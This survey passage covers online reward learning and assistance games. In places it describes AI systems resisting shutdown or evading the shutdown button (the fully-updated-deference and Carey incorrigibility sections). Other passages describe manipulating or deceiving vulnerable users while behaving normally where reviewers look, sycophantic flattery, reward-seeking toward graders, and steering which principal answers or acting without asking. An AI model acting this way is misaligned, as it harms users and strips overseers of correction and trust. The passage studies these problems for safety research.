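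The person's forecast $V$ can be wrong. Suppose the owner believes the server keeps deleted files for a month, when it actually erases them at once. She prefers a clip in which the assistant deletes some old contracts, because she thinks she could get them back. If the assistant knows how the server works and assumes she does too, it will infer that she wants the contracts gone for good. With the bootstrapped model, the assistant can instead attribute her choice to a high $V$ for the state after deletion, and then combine her reward with its own, correct forecast.

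The paper's Alignment Theorem assumes that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between long-run futures. It also assumes that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it, and that the starting point has no lasting effect in this imagined future. Under these assumptions, some pair $(r, V)$ fits all her preferences between clips, and in any pair that fits them, $r$ ranks long-run futures as she does.

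Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all the corners. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At four seconds each, those comparisons would take a person almost 17 hours.

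Learning was slower when expected future reward was large compared with the reward inside the clips. It was faster when both clips in every pair ended in the same state, because $V$ then cancels out. An agent that chooses its own questions can use this. For example, the assistant could show the owner two ways of reaching the same tidy archive, one of which interrupts her twice. It could also ask Alice which food she would choose if both were equally healthy.

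The table shows when each way of interpreting choices leads to a reward that matches the person's preferences, given unlimited data. Knox and colleagues' advantage model assumes that people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one. In the two middle rows, the agent knows how the environment works.

| How the person chooses | Standard model | Advantage model | Bootstrapped return |
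|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward inside the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
| By advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By advantage, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| By reward plus expected future reward | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model does at least as well as the others in every row, but it assumes that the person sees everything relevant in the clip. If she doesn't, the agent can learn to produce clips that look good while something bad happens out of view. The model also assumes that her reward depends on the states the agent uses. Van Roy points out that people may keep track of a situation in their own way, so the agent would also have to learn which states they have in mind. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, but real people may not. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult, and in the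 three-state example, slightly imperfect separation was enough to cause the worst behaviour.

### Asking the parent with the easier answer

An agent that acts while it learns can also affect which answers it gets. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that updates its values as one that selects its own future values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the problem using the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue.

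A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the goal that parent names. Banking is easier, so success as a banker is worth 10 by the banker's reward, while success as a doctor is worth only 1 by the doctor's. The child knows that their mother would say "banker" and their father "doctor". If the child wants to score as highly as possible by whichever goal they end up with, they will ask their mother. They learn nothing from her answer, because they already knew what it would be, and they have in effect chosen their own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

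This happens because the child maximises

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h),$$

where $h$ is everything that happens, $\pi$ is the child's policy and $R$ is a possible reward function. The policy affects both how well the child does by each reward and which reward counts. Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both rewards. The child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would be better by either reward taken on its own.

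Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that rule out such behaviour to different degrees. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it will end up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if the answer to what the reward is depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ for each possible environment $\mu$ such that

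$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know what they will say, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because both careers have a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence it, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask.

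Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White and black each still have a 50% chance of being the side the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent can easily get its reward by losing on purpose, whichever side it plays.

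The converse partly holds. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same optimal behaviour. But the matching process may use reward functions that nobody intended. For example, in the version with independent parents, if both would say "banker", the matching reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

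Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. They defined the mother's answer as the correct one, and compared an ordinary agent with one rewarded according to what the mother would say, whether or not the agent asked her.

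| What the agent knows | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The parents answer independently, at random | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying for an agent that is supposed to ask before it acts. The agent knows what the principal would answer, but it weights both rewards equally until the principal answers, so it avoids asking. An office assistant built this way could expect its owner to refuse permission to delete the contracts, and therefore delete them without asking.

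This doesn't happen in a properly specified assistance game, where what the human wants is fixed and her answers are only evidence about it. If she says yes to "Shall I clear out this old clutter?" 90% of the time whatever the folder contains, the assistant learns nothing from her yes, and an assistant that knows this won't treat it as permission. The danger arises when a system treats the answer itself as the goal, or has a wrong model of how its behaviour affects the answer.

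The proposed remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under some default policy. If we told an agent to maximise the reward that somebody will write and put in an envelope an hour from now, the agent could write its own. If we told it instead to maximise the reward that person would have written had we never turned it on, it would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope. Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process in this way. The agent in the last column of the table is an example, and its default policy is to go straight to the mother.

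This remedy conflicts with part of the case for asking during deployment. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Avoiding this requires settling a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. A fixed default can also exclude helpful influence. An assistant might properly change its owner's answer by telling her about a backup she had forgotten, but if the default policy never mentioned backups, her better-informed answer would not count.

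### Language models and approval

Language models can learn to steer the people who rate them without planning to, because training strengthens whatever earned a good rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. A reviewer who read conversations at random would find a vulnerable user in only one of every 50. Further safety training and filtering by another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

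In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because these changes were made at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But the update had also done well in tests with a small group of users, so asking users whether they liked it had not revealed the fault.

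In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to please whoever grades it. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often. If the principal's answers serve as the grades, a model like this may aim for her approval even where that differs from what she wants. The study covers only one run and did not test whether the model would manipulate anyone.

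All three cases concern training, and none of the models was a deployed agent deciding what to ask. But they show that optimising for people's responses can reward ways of getting approval that people would reject if they understood them. Silver and Sutton want user feedback to adjust an agent's reward. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* replies that a sufficiently capable agent could get more positive feedback by forcing people to give it, or by changing the people themselves.

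### Why a confident agent might stop deferring

In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to accept a no because the human knows something it doesn't. This reason weakens as the robot learns. The best-known statement of this objection is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

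In its main example, an AI considers three possible true rewards. It has begun to optimise the first when it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that the first reward was wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose, to add some numbers, that a compromise between these two would score 4 by either of them, and people left to themselves would score 6 by the right one. The AI should then let them switch it off, even though it is better at optimising than they are, because they know which reward to pursue.

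The AI could instead avoid shutdown, watch people until it has worked out which reward is right, and then optimise that one, for a score of, say, 10. This beats the 6 it expects from shutdown, so the AI resists. As long as it can foresee that it will learn the right reward, it has a reason to keep itself running even before it has finished learning. It might keep asking its principal questions the whole time, so an AI that asks questions doesn't necessarily accept shutdown.

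Arbital argues against trying to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can never learn which reward is right, because that belief would undermine its reason for deferring. The AI trusts people to do well without it only if their behaviour depends on the true reward, and then it can learn about that reward by watching them. If nothing could ever resolve its doubt, the doubt would stop affecting its behaviour, as in the earlier theorem about average rewards.

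If the true reward is among the three, resistance in this example may do no harm, since the principal gets 10 instead of 6. The problem is serious when the true reward is missing, or when the AI misunderstands how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The AI then becomes confident in a wrong reward and treats the principal's objections as already accounted for. Arbital expects this outcome from every prior that anyone currently knows how to write down. The objection is therefore mainly that the prior or the model of people may be wrong, and an AI that is uncertain about the reward still needs both to be right.

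*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have this effect. A human knows whether a parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if it is 1. The human tells the robot which action to take. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot score the risky action as $2 + 52\theta$. If a faulty robot correctly learns from the human that $\theta$ is 1, it scores the risky action at 54, so understanding her makes it value the harmful action more.

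In this game, the loss of 50 occurs 5% of the time, and even the best instructions give an expected result of about −1.05. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot has no incentive to. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot chooses the risky one. This raises the expected result to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can press the button, it takes that route, and the expected result is negative again.

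Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this either. If the reward is large, even a robot without the error shuts down and does no useful work. If it exactly matches the reward the robot expects from continuing, small incentives determine what the robot does. It stays within reach of the button if the detour carries a slight penalty, but takes the detour if that brings a slight extra reward.

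### Replies to the objection

The most direct reply is to give the agent a broader prior, so that it is unlikely to rule out the true reward from the start. If the agent's candidates include the true reward and its model of people is right, it will usually become confident in that reward. Carey objects that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible rewards is intractable. Engineers would have to use approximations, which would also have to be free of serious errors.

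A second reply is to let the agent check its own model. Milli and colleagues suggested that a robot should follow every human order for a fixed period, then test how well its model predicts those orders. If the model predicts them well, the robot starts to act on its own judgement; otherwise it keeps obeying. This catches many errors, but it can't reveal a distinction that the model lacks. Carey gives an example. Suppose an office assistant's model treats archiving a folder and deleting it as one action, "clearing away". For a month the owner orders folders cleared away just as the model predicts, so the assistant passes the test with a perfect score. It then deletes the folders she wanted archived.

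Carey prefers a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify rigorously and can override the rest of the system. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the reward, the prior or the set of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such systems can feasibly be described within the assistance-game framework, but the paper doesn't construct one.

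*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, in which the agent assigns too low a probability to the true goal. In its example, a human and a robot take turns building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side, and goal B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assigns goal A probability $b$.

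Suppose that the human wants A and places her block at the side. A robot that reads her move literally reasons that someone who wanted A would have to do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its probability for A rises to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

which is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. If $b$ was 0.2, for example, it rises only to a third. The robot then puts its own block on top and completes B. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side and also completed B. She has no move that gets her what she wants, however rational the robot believes her to be.

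A pragmatic robot takes into account that the human chose her move with its response in mind. Someone who wanted B would do slightly better to put her block on top, because the literal robot could never misread that. A block at the side therefore signals that she wants A. If the human is perfectly rational, this one move makes the pragmatic robot certain that she wants A, even if it initially assigned A a very low probability.

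Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning gives the best possible strategies for the whole game under two conditions. Each goal must have signals that no other goal shares, and sending them must leave the outcome no worse than if the robot already knew the goal. When both conditions hold, computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions.

The guarantee that the robot becomes certain holds only if people reliably act on very small differences in points. If the robot starts with a 1% probability for A and the players use the noise setting from the paper's plots, someone who wants B gains only about 0.017 points, out of a possible 2, by using the unambiguous move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method in calculations on the block example, without human participants.

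The theorem also assumes that the true goal is on the robot's list and that the robot scores each goal correctly. Its guarantee therefore covers a prior that gives the true goal too little weight, but not a prior that omits it, and not Carey's sign error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot "corrigible" if the human can redirect it to any goal on its list. This is a much weaker property than accepting shutdown even when the list is wrong.

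### What acting while learning adds

Misread answers and wrong priors are as much a problem for up-front learning. A long interview before deployment produces the same misreading if the learner interprets the answers with the same formula. An agent with a fixed reward never defers to its principal, so it can't stop deferring. But people may supervise an agent less closely if they trust it to ask, and that trust would be misplaced once the agent became confident in a wrong reward.

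The main failure that online learning adds is steering, where the assistant influences the answers it learns from. An assistant that isn't yet acting on what it learns can't gain by choosing whom to interview or how to phrase the questions. Once it acts while it learns, it can optimise the timing and wording of each question. Training in rounds carries some of the same risk, because people judge material that the system produces. Language models have learned to flatter their users in this way.

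Developers can limit this by taking some of those choices away from the agent. They could fix who answers each kind of question, and have a separate program list the affected files in a format the owner chose beforehand. The assistant would then have less room to describe a folder of contracts as clutter, although it could still choose when to ask. Its questions would also be less flexible, so it might struggle to explain an unfamiliar situation, which is when the owner most needs an explanation.

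## How far has online reward learning been scaled, and what is missing?

The third claim in Van Roy's notes was that the field still needs reward learning algorithms that can ask during deployment at scale. Three months later, Asghari and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Van Roy, published an algorithm that needs about a tenth as many answers as up-front learning, but it works during training. Other researchers have built an assistant that infers a person's goal while helping, and have proved how well a human and an assistant can learn to cooperate. Each of these results covers only part of what a deployed agent would need.

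### One step of the algorithm

Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model and 200,000 training prompts about writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. The algorithm queries a simulated rater once per prompt, in batches of 64. The rater, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, scores the responses and then chooses between them at random, with probabilities given by the standard choice formula, so it sometimes picks the response it scored lower.

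Each step of the algorithm has five parts:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of the 64 prompts. It picks every next token (a word or part of a word) at random from the five most probable, so that the responses differ.
2. One hundred reward heads score the responses. For each of the 120 possible pairs, every head predicts how likely the rater is to prefer the first response, and the algorithm selects the pair on which these predictions vary most.
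3. The rater chooses between the two responses in that pair.
4. The reward model adjusts to make the 64 new choices more probable. A main head and the language model beneath it adjust first. The 100 heads then adjust one by one, while the language model beneath them stays fixed.
5. The policy adjusts to make responses with high predicted rewards more likely and those with low ones less likely. It uses the pair the rater saw and the pair with the highest and lowest scores. It then does the same for 64 further prompts, using only the reward model's scores.

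The second part avoids questions whose answers would reveal almost nothing. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The heads' predictions agreed most for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." They disagreed most for "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which reading the rater prefers. The heads follow the design with fixed random networks described earlier and add well under 5% to the parameter count.

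The last part includes a small change that keeps training stable. For a response $Y$ compared with $Y'$, the policy update has the strength

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon,$$

where $p(Y \succ Y')$ is the reward model's probability that the rater prefers $Y$. A positive number makes $Y$ more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm applies the formula to each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives $Y$ an 80% chance of winning, then without $\epsilon$ the update raises $Y$ with strength 0.3 and lowers $Y'$ with strength 0.3. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, to pick a number, it raises $Y$ with strength 0.35 and lowers $Y'$ with strength 0.25.

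Asghari and colleagues call $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. Without it, online training improved the policy for a while and then performance collapsed. They could avoid the collapse by going back to an earlier version of the policy, or delay it by learning more slowly, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, which may be worse than either response in the pair. The nudge probably helps by favouring responses the policy already writes. A second term in the update keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters, so it can change a lot over training, but only gradually.

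### Twenty thousand choices and a billion

Asghari and colleagues had the trained and original models answer 1,000 new prompts and measured the win rate, which is the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained model's response. The algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices, or about 310 batches, to reach a win rate that took up-front learning 200,000 choices. The gains reported for earlier methods of choosing questions were two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

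The paper also projects a thousandfold gain, with a million choices doing the work of a billion gathered up front. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rate $w$ after $n$ choices, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for up-front learning. If the true ratio were 1.8, the same calculation would give a gain of about 230. The curve for up-front learning also has to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as anyone gathered in the experiment.

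The tenfold gain was measured using a simulator that both answered the questions and judged the outcome. If the policy learned to exploit a fault in the simulator, its win rate would go up, but real raters might not agree that it had improved. The paper describes the main elements of the method but does not give enough detail to reproduce it.

For a single principal, 20,000 choices are still far too many. If the office assistant's owner took a minute to compare each pair of responses, she would need 333 hours. The assistant would have to learn most of its reward from other people before deployment, then use her answers to learn where she differs from them.

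Choosing questions by disagreement worked less well for Dwaracherla and colleagues, probably because they never updated their language model. The newer algorithm improves the policy after every batch, so the 16 candidates improve too.

Most online methods for language models instead add a bonus to the training objective to encourage wider coverage, according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that such bonuses can waste a huge number of questions. One of their examples has three possible responses, one good and two equally bad. An existing method favours the bad responses because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one. But the rater is then given the two bad responses to compare with each other, which doesn't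 reduce that uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest reward to the penalty for leaving the initial policy, reaching about 240 million rounds at a ratio of 20.

Li and Yan's method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Its regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, and depends only polynomially on the problem's other quantities. The proof covers a bandit with no prompts.

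### Exploring with annotators and with users

All these methods seek out and try responses whose reward is uncertain. This is safe with paid annotators. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this case from a service that learns from its own users, where every response matters.

The proposed algorithm uses slightly different rules for users and annotators. With users, it chooses both responses by double Thompson sampling, the rule that worked best for Dwaracherla and colleagues. With annotators, it chooses only the first response that way. For the second, it picks the response for which the heads' predictions differ most about how it compares with the first.

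Liu and colleagues compared these two rules with one based only on uncertainty. In their experiments, language models wrote summaries and a reward model took the place of the rater. The researchers measured the quality of the responses shown during learning and of the final policy.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses shown while learning | Speed at which the policy improves |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses likely to be good | Best | Slowest |
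| One likely to be good, one informative | Between the two | Fastest |
| Whichever pair is most uncertain | Worst | Between the two |

The most informative questions therefore gave the worst experience to whoever saw the responses. In a summarising task the harm is small, because a bad summary wastes a little of the reader's time. But if the uncertain response is an email to a client or a command that deletes files, trying it may be what the agent was supposed to avoid. A deployed agent should hold back the high-disagreement responses that a training algorithm would select, and ask the principal about them.

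The two goals also need different measures of success. A win rate averages per-prompt scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a new assistant does slightly better than the old one on ordinary requests, but wipes an archive on one request in 10,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance of missing this, and a single occurrence would lower the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet if each ordinary improvement adds 1 point and each lost archive subtracts 50,000, the new assistant scores about 4 points per request lower than the old one on average.

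Even the rule for users does not solve this problem, because it minimises total regret and counts a disastrous response as just one lost comparison. Testing for rare failures also takes far more data. If 1,000 requests pass without a disaster, a tester can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, she needs about 300,000 requests without a disaster, or a way to produce dangerous situations more often than they occur naturally.

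A deployed agent can still ask informative questions by describing plans instead of trying them, much as Reddy and colleagues showed people simulated behaviour. But an owner comparing two plans has to rely on the agent's forecast of what each would do, whereas an annotator comparing two summaries can read the finished text.

### An assistant that works out the goal as it helps

Laidlaw and colleagues come closer to learning during deployment. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the design, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1, and doing so wrongly loses 1.

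Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which failed. The assistant had to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, from a reward that also depended on the person's actions. Early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The basic version built 0% of the house, and a version with adjustments to the reward and training objective built about 7%. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from acting.

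Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. One neural network has four outputs:

- the actions that look promising for the assistant
- the total reward it can expect from the current situation
- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the person's likely next action

The assistant then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind strong Go and chess programs, which simulates many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The planner uses the last two outputs in place of the rules and score that a board game would provide, and it averages the reward over all the possibilities for the house.

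Because the reward adds up block by block, the network can calculate the expected reward of placing a block from the probabilities for that position, without listing the $10^{400}$ goals. If the assistant gives a block a probability $p$ of being right, placing it earns $2p - 1$ on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. Few rewards outside such a game are sums of separate parts. For example, the value of a contract to a firm may depend on which other contracts still exist.

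Laidlaw and colleagues needed simulated people to train the assistant, so they recorded 18 sessions of five volunteers building houses, with a human expert helping in half of the sessions. Simulated people that only maximised the reward built far faster than the volunteers and predicted their actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The best results came from simulated people that combined imitation of the volunteers with planning, and these built at roughly human speed.

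The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on current practice. The first predicts the person's next action and takes it when confident, like a code autocomplete tool. The second starts from the first and learns to imitate the human expert. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated sessions and ratings out of 5 from 16 real people.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated person placed or removed | Helpfulness rated by real people |
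|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Each of the 16 people built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with the human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed other blocks that were wrong in the same way.

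The imitating assistant was a fairly weak baseline, since it learned from only nine recorded sessions with the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on human comparisons, because it is hard for a rater to judge a single step in such a game, such as whether the assistant should have moved left or up.

This counts as reward learning during deployment because the assistant revises its estimate of the goal while a real person depends on its work. But it learns by watching and never asks questions, because the game gives the two players no way to talk. It also doesn't need to ask before acting. A wrong block loses 1 and anyone can remove it, so guessing is reasonable whenever the assistant is more likely right than wrong. In the earlier folder example, where a wrong action loses 500 and a right one gains 10, guessing would make sense only if the chance of being right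 were above 98%.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero has no guarantee that its assistant is close to the best possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, from July 2026, provides guarantees for a simpler game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In each round, the human has a preference that only she can see. She takes an action, the assistant sees it and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

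The office's owner might mark the calendar each morning with one of ten colours, and the assistant would then choose one of 100 ways to arrange her day. If nobody has told the assistant what the colours mean, the two have to develop a code while they use it. A colour that is easy to interpret may not be the one she would otherwise have picked.

The paper compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Once the assistant's policy is known, the owner's best reply is easy to find, but the assistant alone has $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible policies. The paper therefore sets a lower standard, which is a fraction $\alpha$ of the best total:

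$$\text{regret} = \alpha \times \text{best total reward} - \text{actual total reward}, \qquad \alpha = 1-\tfrac1e \approx 0.63 .$$

The algorithms run in polynomial time, which roughly means computation stays manageable as the game grows. Their regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so in the long run the pair gets at least 63% of the best possible average reward.

The proof relies on diminishing returns. Adding a colour with its own arrangement helps on some mornings, but it helps less when the existing colours already cover most of them. Efficient methods for such problems can reach 63% of the optimum. In the paper's scheme, the owner uses one to plan for both sides and rarely changes her plan. The assistant treats each colour as a separate bandit problem and adapts when the rewards change. If the two agree in advance on a code for announcing a new plan, the assistant doesn't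 have to work out the new plan by trial and error, and regret falls to the order of $\sqrt T$. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

No efficient learning algorithm can probably guarantee more than 63%. Suppose that each arrangement suits some kinds of morning and not others, and the colours serve only as signals. With ten colours, the pair can use at most ten arrangements, so finding the best policies means finding the ten arrangements that together suit the most mornings. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the optimum is NP-hard. The paper shows that an efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee for the game could be used to beat this fraction for maximum coverage too. This would imply that RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

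The limit applies to the hardest cases, and many real ones may be easier. It also depends on the owner having fewer signals than preferences. If she had a separate colour for every kind of morning, the assistant could learn the best arrangement for each, and the coverage problem would disappear. An owner who can answer questions in words has a great many signals, although long answers take more of her time.

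Other assumptions also make the result less applicable to an assistant in an office. The assistant sees the true reward after every round, whereas in online reward learning the agent never does. Each round starts afresh, so the assistant's actions have no lasting effects. The owner has to run a sophisticated algorithm, whereas real people mostly just say what they want. The bound is also loose for realistic lengths of time. With ten colours and 100 arrangements, it takes about $10^{11}$ rounds to drop below the trivial bound of losing everything, even ignoring the logarithms.

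### What a deployed agent would need

The table lists eight things a scalable algorithm for asking during deployment would have to do, with the results that come closest to each.

| The agent must | Closest results | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Represent reward uncertainty cheaply | Asghari and colleagues: 100 heads for under 5% more parameters | Evidence that the heads disagree where the agent is wrong |
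| Ask according to expected loss | Jeon and Van Roy: an agent that weighs regret against information in a bandit | A large model that estimates how bad a mistake would be |
| Account for delayed consequences | Marklund and Van Roy: separate reward and forecast, on a small grid; Laidlaw and colleagues: planning in a building game | A method that does both, with real people's choices |
| Ask before an irreversible act and cope with slow answers | Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy: agents that consult a mentor before acting | Learned rewards, and answers that arrive late |
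| Update without collapse or forgetting | Asghari and colleagues: the nudge; Laidlaw and colleagues: a penalty on changed predictions | Tests of whether rare lessons survive later updates |
| Ask ever more rarely | Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy: proofs for mentors; Jeon and Van Roy: a bound for a bandit | A useful rate for complex situations |
| Pose answerable questions | Saunders and colleagues, Khan and colleagues: people judge facts better with AI help | Tests of questions about what people want |
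| Gain nothing by steering answers | Armstrong and colleagues: learning that the agent's actions can't influence | A version for large models that still allows helpful explanations |

Every row has some result, but the results come from very different settings. Methods that work with large models choose questions for training, while methods that ask before irreversible acts have proofs only for simple models of the world. Combining the two takes more than adding one to the other.

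The algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, for example, chooses which pair to ask about, but it always asks the rater one question for every prompt in every batch. A deployed version would need a threshold for asking that also reflects the size of the possible loss. Wang recommends testing warning signals for language models, too, against labelled examples of actual harm. An office has few such examples, and developers can't let the assistant destroy real archives to create more. They could build copies of an office with fake archives and check whether the signal rises before the assistant deletes something it shouldn't.

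Learning faster from answers can make matters worse if the agent interprets them wrongly. Marklund and colleagues proved that when people look ahead, the standard choice formula can make an agent learn value as if it were reward. This matters little in the experiments on single responses, because the agent has no later steps to get stuck in after one reply. But for an agent that works for weeks, a more efficient algorithm with the same formula would reach the wrong reward after fewer questions. To extend their method to conversations and agents, Asghari and colleagues suggest adding Marklund and Van Roy's separate model of expected future rewards.

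Besides collapsing, an agent that keeps learning can forget what it was taught. An owner might explain once that a folder is under a court order, then answer 20,000 questions about newsletters and meetings. Each update changes the same network slightly, and together the updates could gradually erase what it learned about the folder without lowering its average accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when the part of the network that predicts the house adapted too much to the most recent designs. They added a penalty for departing from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, although the margins of error overlap. A deployed agent could also keep a permanent record of important answers and check it before each risky action, much as Plaut and colleagues' agent searches its record of mentor answers.

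Slow answers would require changes too. The training loop can wait until all 64 choices are in before it updates anything, but the office assistant has to decide what to do between asking on Friday evening and hearing back on Monday. It could do work that is good under every plausible reward, as in the pie example, but it would need to identify that work and notice if the delay itself became harmful.

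Some of the requirements also conflict. Asking the owner less and less often saves her time while her wishes stay the same, but the agent will miss it when they change. Having an AI system simplify the questions makes them easier to answer, but it also gives the agent more room to steer her answers. A designer would have to trade these off, and the right balance is probably different for an assistant that edits newsletters than for one that manages legal records.

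Laidlaw and colleagues suggest testing more of these abilities together by treating a conversation as an assistance game. One language model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant talks to that user over many turns, and another model that knows the task judges the result. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, unlike one rewarded only for its next reply. It would also gain less from fooling the user, because the judge would still give it a low score. Researchers could add delayed answers and irreversible actions to these simulations and count severe failures separately, without harming anyone. The simulated user would be the weak point. In the building game, assistants trained with unrealistic simulated people helped least. Similarly, if a simulated owner never considers court orders, an assistant can't learn from it to ask about them.

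## Do AI agents in use ask when the stakes are high?

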